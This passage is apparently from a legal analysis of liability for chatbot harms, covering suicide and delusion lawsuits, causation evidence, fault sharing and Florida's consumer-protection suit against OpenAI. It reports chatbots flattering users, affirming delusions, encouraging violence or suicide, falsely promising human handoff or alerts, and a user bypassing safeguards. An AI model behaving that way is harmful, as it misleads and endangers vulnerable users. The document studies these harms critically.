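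OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, arguing that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Carrier Management (2025) reported. *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* reports that Adam wrote in the chats that a higher dose of his medication had worsened his depression and made him suicidal, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

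Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but most people who have such thoughts do not take their own lives. The medication could have been a cause alongside ChatGPT. The referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT did not encourage him consistently, though a hotline number does little good if the next reply helps with the plan. OpenAI's claim that people had ignored him may damage the Raines' case most because, if true, it makes it less certain that a sign left in his room would have saved him.

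OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal. By 17 December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. No ruling on causation had appeared in the coordinated cases by early December 2026.

### Evidence that chatbots cause or worsen delusions

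Plaintiffs such as Jacob Irwin, who allege that ChatGPT caused or worsened a delusion, need a different kind of medical evidence. The most detailed study of delusional conversations with chatbots is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026). The team, based mainly at Stanford, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Many came from a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

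The team defined 28 features of messages, such as endorsing a delusion, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers then read every message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed the label for 69 of 81 suicidal messages, but for only 82 of 133 violent ones.

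The researchers found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots'. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Chatbots responded very differently to suicidal and violent thoughts:

| User expressed | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
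|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts (82 messages) | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

In one passage the researchers put the rate of encouraging violence at 17% instead of a third, possibly because they confused it with the rate of discouraging violence. Even the lower figure is alarming, but it comes from a small, non-random sample of users.

Selection bias seriously limits what this study can show about causation. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so everyone in the sample had the outcome a plaintiff would want to explain. They had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots also flatter people who have no delusions, so a high rate of sycophancy among 19 deluded users cannot by itself explain why they became deluded.

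Another difficulty is reverse causation, since the illness may cause the chatbot use. People in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit in which ChatGPT allegedly answered 1,460 messages from a manic user within 48 hours. The mania could have produced the messages, the replies could have fed the mania, or both. Similarly, romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and stay longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations, and they had no official diagnoses or data on mental health outcomes.

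Clinical reports include the diagnoses that this study lacked. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, in which Olsen and colleagues identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review counts only cases that psychiatrists happened to record, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily, so her doctors could not isolate the chatbot's effect.

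The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin reviewed media reports and concluded that chatbots may encourage delusional thinking, especially in vulnerable people. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* quotes his concern that a feedback loop between user and chatbot could "deepen and sustain delusions". But according to Slashdot, many researchers doubt that AI could induce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable, and Morrin prefers the neutral term "AI-associated delusions". This dispute matters less in court than in medicine, because if a chatbot's replies turn a manageable suspicion into a psychotic episode, the company can be liable for the added harm even if it did not create the suspicion.

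A randomised experiment would be the best way to separate cause from effect, but researchers could not ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. This is evidence that talking to a chatbot can change someone's mental health, though the change was an improvement and the trial did not concern delusions.

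In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Participants who used it more reported greater loneliness at the end. But they had chosen how much to use it, so the trial could not show whether heavy use caused their loneliness or resulted from it.

### From group figures to one case

Suppose that a reliable population study eventually found that 2 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a year without heavy chatbot use and 3 in 100,000 with it. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without, in this case 1.5. Of every three heavy users who fell ill, two would have done so anyway. The probability that the chatbot caused a particular heavy user's illness is therefore one in three, or about 33%. In general:

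probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A plaintiff with no other evidence would lose, because a 33% probability of causation does not meet the "more likely than not" standard. The probability exceeds 50% only when the relative risk (RR) is above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

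The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that chatbots never prevent an illness. Suppose two people in a group of 100,000 would have fallen ill without a chatbot. The chatbot prevents one of those illnesses but makes two other people ill. There are still three cases, and RR is still 1.5, but the chatbot caused two of the three, or 67%.

Another assumption is that the plaintiff is typical of the group. At the same average risks, a million heavy users would have 30 cases instead of 20. Suppose all ten extra cases occurred among 100,000 isolated users, who would otherwise have had two. They would then have 12 cases, so their RR is 6 and the probability of causation is 83%. For everyone else, that probability is zero. An isolated plaintiff should therefore ask an expert for figures on isolated users.

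A detailed chat log can provide even more specific evidence. Suppose it contains exchanges that are four times as likely if the chatbot made the difference as if it did not. The starting probability of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2, then rises to 67%, or odds of 4 to 2. Nobody can measure exactly how much more likely the exchanges are, but jurors make similar judgements whenever they decide how much a witness's testimony supports one side.

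A chat log helps a plaintiff most when it shows the user changing their mind after a reply. If Soelberg had written that the printer was probably just a printer, then changed his mind when ChatGPT called it a surveillance device, the log would be strong evidence that the reply influenced him. The evidence would be much weaker if he had stated a settled conclusion and ChatGPT had merely agreed. A company can also use the log, for example to show that the user ignored every reply that challenged their beliefs.

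Lawyers could use the method of Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval test and give Soelberg's conversations to a safer model that was available at the time. If that model questions his beliefs, the plaintiff has evidence of what Soelberg would have read instead. But lawyers may not be able to tell from the chat log how he would have reacted, because it leaves out his sleep, his medication and what other people told him.

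### Dividing responsibility with the user

A user may be partly to blame even if the chatbot was a cause of the harm. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the plaintiff's damages fall by the plaintiff's share. California applies this rule to both negligence and strict liability. If the man who stopped his medication after a chatbot endorsed his calling suffered losses of $1 million, and jurors found him 40% responsible because he ignored his doctor, he would receive $600,000.

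OpenAI raised comparative fault in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, along with misuse and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as attributing the harm partly to "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking three rules by using ChatGPT without his parents' permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures.

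In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would find that difficult to argue because it has a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, and a company has little reason to forbid something it does not expect anyone to do. Jurors could give more weight to Adam Raine's alleged bypassing of the safeguards if he went to great lengths to do it. But if a distressed teenager could get past the safeguards easily, the Raines could argue that the safeguards were defective.

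Jurors could still treat the breaches as ordinary fault on Adam's part and reduce his parents' damages. They would have to judge him by the care expected of someone his age, not of an adult. New Jersey's highest court went further in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), refusing to count a hospital patient's self-injury against her because the hospital had a duty to prevent such acts. The Raines could use this reasoning only if a court decided that OpenAI had a comparable duty to Adam.

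Nobody accuses Suzanne Adams of contributing to her own death, but comparative fault could still reduce what her estate and family receive. In California, each defendant usually pays only its percentage of non-economic damages, such as compensation for the loss of a mother's companionship. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar, and the bar owed only its 20% share of those damages. If jurors assigned 75% of the fault to Soelberg and 25% to OpenAI, the company would owe a quarter of the non-economic damages, though it could still owe all of the economic damages.

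### Criminal responsibility in *Chail* and *Carter*

A user's criminal conviction does not rule out a civil claim against the company behind the chatbot, since more than one party can be responsible for the same harm. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them romantic or sexual, with Sarai, a chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise.

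Chail pleaded guilty to charges that included an offence under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 an English judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, sentenced him in *R v Chail* to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. Chail had joined Replika only in December 2021, after forming his plan.

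Replika's maker was not a defendant, so the court did not decide whether the company was liable. If someone had sued the company, the timing would have been strong evidence that Sarai did not give Chail the idea. The plaintiff would have needed to show that Chail might have abandoned the plan without Sarai's encouragement.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts manslaughter case in which a free speech defence failed, a person, not a chatbot, gave the encouragement. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, took his own life in 2014, after she had urged him to in many text messages. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because, when Roy became frightened and broke off the attempt, she told him by phone to resume it. He did not base the conviction on the text messages, because Roy had still been making his own decisions when she sent them.

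The judge's distinction is useful in chatbot cases. Months of agreement may leave jurors unsure whether the user would have acted anyway, but encouragement just as he is about to turn back is much stronger evidence of causation. The alleged reply about the sign in Adam Raine's room is closer to Carter's phone call than the earlier exchanges are, because Raine had just written that he wanted someone to stop him. It is still weaker evidence than the call, because he had not yet begun the attempt that killed him.

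Zane Shamblin's parents rely partly on California's manslaughter law in their civil suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. They could cite *Carter* to argue that words can legally cause a suicide. But Carter knew Roy and understood what she was telling him to do, while a model has no criminal intent, so the parents would have to rely on the conduct of the people who built and supervised it. They may have better evidence than the prosecutors in *Carter* did, because a complete chat log would contain ChatGPT's exact words. The prosecutors had no recording of the decisive call and relied on a message in which Carter later described it to a friend.

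## Which companies and people can be held liable

Several companies and people may have shaped a single reply, and a plaintiff can sue all of them. Suppose a companion app tells a man that his mother is spying on him. One company developed the underlying model, and a second fine-tuned it on affectionate conversations. The deployer, which runs the app, used a system prompt to give the chatbot its persona. The deployer's chief executive approved the release. A cloud company supplied the computing power and owned shares in the deployer.

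| Party | What it controls | Likely claims |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, reward signals, tests before release | Negligence; design defect and failure to warn, as a component maker if another company sells the app |
| Fine-tuner | Changes to the model's behaviour, including any loss of safeguards | The same claims, mainly for what it changed |
| Deployer | Persona, system prompt, memory, age checks, monitoring | Strict liability for the finished product; negligence; misrepresentation |
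| Investor or infrastructure supplier | Money and computing power, sometimes a say in the release | Component supply; aiding and abetting |
| Executive | Release date, testing budget, response to warnings | Negligence, if personally involved |

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the two Soelberg estates can sue it without knowing which stage made the chatbot so agreeable. In the companion app case, the developer could blame the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuner could blame the persona. The man's lawyers would need evidence from all three companies.

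### Google, Alphabet and the founders in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that ran Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her complaint alleges that the two men had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, and that Google refused to release it in 2021 on safety grounds. They left that November to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both men.

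In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Judge Conway reasoned that Google would not be a supplier merely because Character Technologies had used publicly released Google technology similar to LaMDA. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. She alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led her son to read too much into its words.

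Conway also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. As evidence of knowledge, the complaint cited Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers, including a concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway distinguished the alleged help from that in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court rejected claims that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting ISIS use services open to everyone.

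The evidence might not have supported the claim about Google's knowledge. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to correct the problem after 2021. Google could have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing, years later, that another company's app was defective. Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

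Garcia dropped her claims against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Conway dismissed them without prejudice, so Garcia could have filed them again, and did not rule on whether a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's part in a chatbot.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia replied that they had controlled Character Technologies so completely that its contacts with Florida counted as theirs. This alter ego argument is hard to win because she would have had to show that the company had no real independent existence and that the founders had used it for an improper purpose that injured her. She alleged that they set up the company to get round Google's safety rules and left behind "a shell of a company".

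Conway denied the founders' motion but allowed them to refile it after 90 days, to give Garcia time to gather evidence. Garcia's lawyers announced in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, but Conway had left that question open. The case settled in January 2026 without a trial on any of these claims.

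### The claims against Microsoft and Sam Altman

The bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that Microsoft "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization" and endorsed the model, as Carrier Management reported. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short, according to Fortune (2025).

The allegation about approval is much more useful to the bank, because investors are not normally liable for a company's torts merely for profiting from it. In *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a California appeals court set out when strict liability extends to a company that did not make the finished product. The company must have benefited directly from sales, played a necessary part in bringing the product to market, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. If Microsoft could have stopped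 or delayed GPT-4o, the bank has a good argument that Microsoft had such influence. In its published safety document for the model, OpenAI thanks Microsoft teams for their "partnership on safe deployment", which shows that they were involved but not that they could block a release.

The bank's case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also concerns the launch of GPT-4o. The bank alleges that he personally brought forward the release and overrode objections from the safety team, Courthouse News reported. California law does not make executives liable for everything their companies do, but they are liable for torts that they direct or personally take part in. The bank can connect Altman's decision to Adams's death if staff warned him that the model endorsed delusions, but the connection is much weaker if they were worried about computer hacking.

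Strict liability applies less readily to an executive such as Altman, because OpenAI supplied ChatGPT. But his conduct could expose OpenAI to punitive damages even if he pays nothing himself. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a corporation generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct.

Altman is also a defendant in the Raine and Lyons suits and in cases brought by states. Florida sued him and OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer protection law. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* also lists a fraudulent misrepresentation claim against OpenAI alone. Law360 reported that Texas also named Altman in its October suit.

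By early December 2026, there was no reported ruling in the coordinated California cases or Lyons's federal suit on whether Altman or Microsoft would be liable if the allegations against them were true.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the chatbot as a defendant

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on whether a company that deploys a chatbot can deny responsibility for what it says. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, did not allow applications after travel.

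In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and had failed to do so. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

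The case is famous for Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the airline may not have said this explicitly, although Sookman (2024) writes that it did. According to the decision, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

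*Moffatt* is good support for holding a deployer liable for its chatbot's replies, although a small-claims decision from British Columbia does not bind other courts. It is weaker support for liability when a chatbot affirms a user's false belief, because Air Canada's chatbot introduced the error itself, and the error concerned the airline's own rules, which a customer could expect it to get right. If the chatbot had agreed with a passenger who believed that the cabin crew were following him, Air Canada could have argued that nobody should rely on an airline's booking assistant about that. Moffatt made no claim against whoever built the software, so the tribunal did not consider how a developer and a deployer should share liability.

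Negligent misrepresentation covers financial loss, so a tenant who lost her savings after a chatbot called her legal claim strong might sue on that basis. However, American courts usually require a false statement of fact, and the company would describe the chatbot's reply as an opinion about her prospects. She would have a better case against a company that sold her a chatbot as a legal assistant than against one that offered a general chatbot.

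Nobody sues the chatbot itself, because the law does not recognise it as a person. It cannot own property, so it could not pay damages, and a court order to change its behaviour would have to go to the company that controls it. Corporations can be defendants only because the law grants them legal personality. A legislature could do the same for chatbots, but a company might then shift its liabilities to a chatbot that had no money.

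In *Garcia*, Conway noted that Character.AI's chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. She cited a 1983 decision about a cat called Blackie, whose owners charged the public to hear it speak.

An employer can be liable for an employee's torts, but a chatbot cannot itself be at fault, so plaintiffs have to find fault in what people did or a defect in what they supplied. A California statute in force since January 2026 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or blame other parties.

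### A supportive friend on someone else's model

In a harder hypothetical case, a small company downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and gives it a "supportive friend" persona. A user tells the chatbot that his neighbour is pumping gas into his flat. The chatbot replies that it believes him and that he is right to defend himself, and he attacks the neighbour.

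The neighbour's lawyers could start by testing which company's choices made the difference. Suppose they present the user's messages 100 times to the model in the app and 100 times to a comparable model, with and without the persona, and count how often each confirms the delusion:

| | Neutral prompt | "Supportive friend" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the app | 10 | 60 |
| Comparable model | 5 | 15 |

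Removing the persona would have prevented 50 of the 60 affirmations, and changing the model would have prevented 45, so each company's choice is probably a but-for cause of the reply. The persona was dangerous mainly because this model responded to it so strongly.

Under US tort law, the small company has a weaker defence than the model's developer. It sold the finished product, chose the model and the persona, and could have run this test before launch. It can also see users' conversations, while the developer cannot see them or recall copies of the model that others have downloaded. The developer would argue that its model did fairly well with a neutral prompt and that the small company introduced the danger.

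The neighbour would answer that a model this sensitive to a friendly persona is a defective component. To use the other route in *Garcia*, he would need evidence that the developer helped build the app, because publishing a model for anyone to download is not substantial participation. He could also sue for negligence if the developer had seen the same problem in its own tests and released the model without telling deployers. A clear warning in the model's documentation would greatly help the developer's defence, since the developer has no direct contact with users.

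How much the neighbour collects could depend on whether negligence or strict liability applies. Suppose jurors award him $1 million for pain and suffering and assign 50% of the fault to the small company, 20% to the developer and 30% to the user. The small company has only $100,000 and the user has nothing. In a California negligence case, each company owes only its own share of such damages, so the neighbour would receive $100,000 from the small company and $200,000 from the developer.

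The neighbour could collect more from the developer under strict liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in one product's chain of distribution cannot reduce what each owes the plaintiff by dividing these damages among themselves. If the developer was strictly liable for a defective component, the neighbour could probably collect the companies' combined share, $700,000, from the developer alone.

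The EU's new Product Liability Directive assigns these roles more explicitly. A company that markets a product under its own name is a manufacturer, so the small company is liable if its app is defective. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product and the component made the product defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the small company's instructions. A fine-tuner that substantially modified the model outside the developer's control and then released it would also count as a manufacturer.

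If the small company were based outside the EU, the neighbour could also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If it had neither, he could sue a company that handled storage or shipping, though an app seldom has one. A distributor would become liable if he asked it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it did not do so within a month.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published the model for research would probably be exempt. A company that gave the model away to attract customers to its paid services would find the exemption harder to claim. Some open-weight licences also restrict use so heavily that the model may not count as open source. The small company remains liable whether or not the model's publisher is exempt. Each liable company owes the full compensation,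 and a third party's contribution to the harm, here the user's attack, does not reduce it. National law decides whether that compensation includes pain and suffering.

### Terms of use, indemnities and insurance

The small company's terms of use probably require users to accept the risk of relying on the chatbot and to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The neighbour never agreed to those terms, so they do not bind him. If Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, as the bank alleges, its terms do not bind her estate either.

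A user who accepted an arbitration clause may have to arbitrate, and so may his estate in a survival action. But wrongful death claims belong to the relatives, and California courts have generally refused to send them to arbitration based on the dead person's agreement, except in some medical malpractice cases. A family could therefore have one claim before an arbitrator and another before a jury.

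Minors can usually cancel contracts they make. Garcia did this on her son's behalf, and Conway did not dismiss her claim for the company's gains from his subscription and data, partly because the parties disputed whether a contract existed.

A company may be unable to rely on the arbitration clause in a user's contract if it is not a party to that contract. In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' antitrust suit into arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim itself, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

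Waivers of liability are weaker than arbitration clauses. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a consumer's claim for physical injury from a defective new product. The EU directive forbids companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability under the directive. Air Canada also raised a contractual defence against Moffatt, but the tribunal rejected it because the airline never provided the relevant terms.

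An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The model's licence might require the small company to indemnify the developer for claims about the app. The neighbour could still sue the developer, which would then have to recover the money from the small company. If that company has only $100,000, the developer bears most of the loss.

Insurance could make up the shortfall, but standard business policies increasingly exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion does not change who is liable, but it can reduce what the neighbour collects, even though he never agreed to it. In California, someone who wins a judgment for bodily injury can collect from the defendant's insurer only within the limits of the policy, so the insurer owes the neighbour nothing if the small company's policy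 excludes harm from generative AI.

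## Deceptive and unfair practices

A tort plaintiff has to prove that the defendant caused a particular person's injury. Under consumer protection law, a government can challenge how a company treats its customers in general. A state that sued OpenAI over sycophancy would therefore not have to prove what Soelberg would have done if ChatGPT had doubted him.

### The tests

Most American law on the subject follows the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the act, and the states have similar laws.

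A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The government does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. When a company aims its marketing at a particular group, such as children or people with a serious illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

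A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A small loss to many people can be substantial, and so can a serious health risk. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough.

Evidence about groups carries more weight under these tests than in tort law. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models sided with users. That rate is good evidence of a general practice, though it cannot show that a chatbot ended a particular friendship. An arbitration clause in ChatGPT's terms of use does not bind a state, because the state never accepted those terms.

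However, legislators designed these laws for dealings between sellers and customers. If Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, as the bank alleges, she was not a customer. The federal unfairness test covers only injury to consumers. Civil penalties would also go to the government, not to her family.

### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The suit grew partly out of the Florida State University shooting, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, but it covers far more than that attack.

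Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They allege unfair practices, deceptive practices, unconscionable practices (grossly one-sided terms that customers have no real chance to refuse) and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

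The state had a practical reason to add tort counts, because its consumer protection act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Much of the complaint is about deaths, including Adam Raine's. OpenAI can argue that the act does not cover these deaths, and the state can reply that it cites them as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, not to seek compensation for them under the act.

Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman "make money through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it". Under the state's theory, agreement prolongs conversations, and long conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

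Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT allegedly told him that he was on the verge of a great discovery. It said he would need the paid version to work out his theory, and he upgraded immediately. The upgrade is the most useful fact for Florida because it connects the affirmation directly to a payment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found in the logs that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%.

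Other evidence in the complaint is much weaker. The Florida Attorney General cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". People ask many questions to which the right answer is yes, so the ratio is weak evidence that ChatGPT affirms false beliefs. The state also alleges that sycophancy was a feature OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to manipulate users. OpenAI has described the worst episode that year as a training mistake, which it reversed within days. Florida can prove deception without proving that OpenAI planned to manipulate anyone, but it will probably need the company's internal documents to show that engagement was the purpose.

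### Advertising, self-description and agreement

Florida combines complaints about OpenAI's marketing, ChatGPT's statements about itself and ChatGPT's readiness to agree with users. The legal tests apply very differently to each of these.

OpenAI's marketing is the easiest target for a deception claim, because the company made the statements itself, to the public, and free speech is a weak defence for misleading advertising. Florida objects to assurances that safety is core to OpenAI's mission and that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and it quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". But the law tolerates puffery, meaning vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on, and the remarks about the mission and the experts may qualify. The claim about teenagers is more concrete. A court could compare it with how ChatGPT treats them, and it is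 plainly material to a parent.

The FTC has already used this approach against an AI company, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had not tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement finalised in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers. A similar order against OpenAI might have little effect on harmful affirmation, since the company could delete a slogan without making the model less agreeable. The unfairness test adds little here because the chatbot, rather than the slogan, causes the injury.

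Florida also alleges that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics by using first-person pronouns and emotive language. The pronoun objection is weak, since no reasonable adult thinks that "I found three recipes" is a claim to be alive. "I understand you" is closer to a false claim, but it could mean only that the program has processed the request. Children may read more into it. Cheng and colleagues found, however, that a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how much a reply swayed people, so removing such language might not make a chatbot's agreement less persuasive.

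A chatbot's specific claims about what it can do are a better basis for a case. According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing the conversation to a human when it was not. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans for suicide, and then did not. A court can check such statements against how the software works. They are material because someone who believes help is coming may not look for it elsewhere. A false promise of help could also be unfair, since a user in crisis has no reasonable way to discover that it is false.

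Agreement with a user's belief fits the deception test poorly. Florida alleges that when Soelberg's mother was annoyed that he had switched off a printer, ChatGPT called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". A reasonable consumer would probably not have believed that. OpenAI does not aim ChatGPT at people with psychosis, so the rule about targeted groups may not help either. Materiality also concerns decisions about the product, and the statement affected what Soelberg thought of his mother. Brooks has a better claim because he allegedly relied on what ChatGPT told him when he bought a subscription.

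A state could avoid these difficulties by suing OpenAI for not telling customers that ChatGPT's answers lean towards what they already think. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a source of answers, so a customer might reasonably want to know about this bias. Leaving it out could mislead healthy people as well as ill ones. The tenant, for example, would have given much less weight to ChatGPT's opinion of her claim against her landlord if she had known about it. Her loss was purely financial, a kind of loss that consumer protection law covers more readily than product liability law does.

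OpenAI would answer that it has written publicly about sycophancy and warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But few customers read a company's technical posts, and the warning does not mention sycophancy. The bigger problem for the state is that a court might order only a clearer warning, which would only partly protect users.

An unfairness claim fits a chatbot's agreement with users better than a deception claim, because the state does not have to identify a false statement. To show harm, it could point to serious illness in a few users or smaller losses among many. OpenAI would argue that users can avoid the harm by asking for criticism or checking elsewhere, but they have little reason to do that if they don't know the chatbot is flattering them.

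The court would then weigh the benefits of the extra agreement, much as a jury does in a design defect case. OpenAI could cite Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence that even slanted advice is useful, and the state could reply that participants in that research did not enjoy the extra flattery.

Florida has an additional argument because its courts have used two definitions of unfairness, and the state relies on both. One is essentially the federal test. The older one, which the Florida Attorney General takes from a 2003 decision, covers a practice that conflicts with settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. A judge applying the older definition would not have to weigh a chatbot's benefits to everyone else before ruling that its exploitation of lonely children is unfair. That flexibility helps the state but gives companies little idea of how much a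 chatbot can agree with users before a court would find the practice unfair.

### Penalties and the state of the Florida case

Florida wants damages, a permanent injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. For a misleading advertisement seen by a million Floridians, the maximum would be $10,000 if the court counted the advertisement as one violation and $10 billion if it counted each viewer, though a judge could impose far less.

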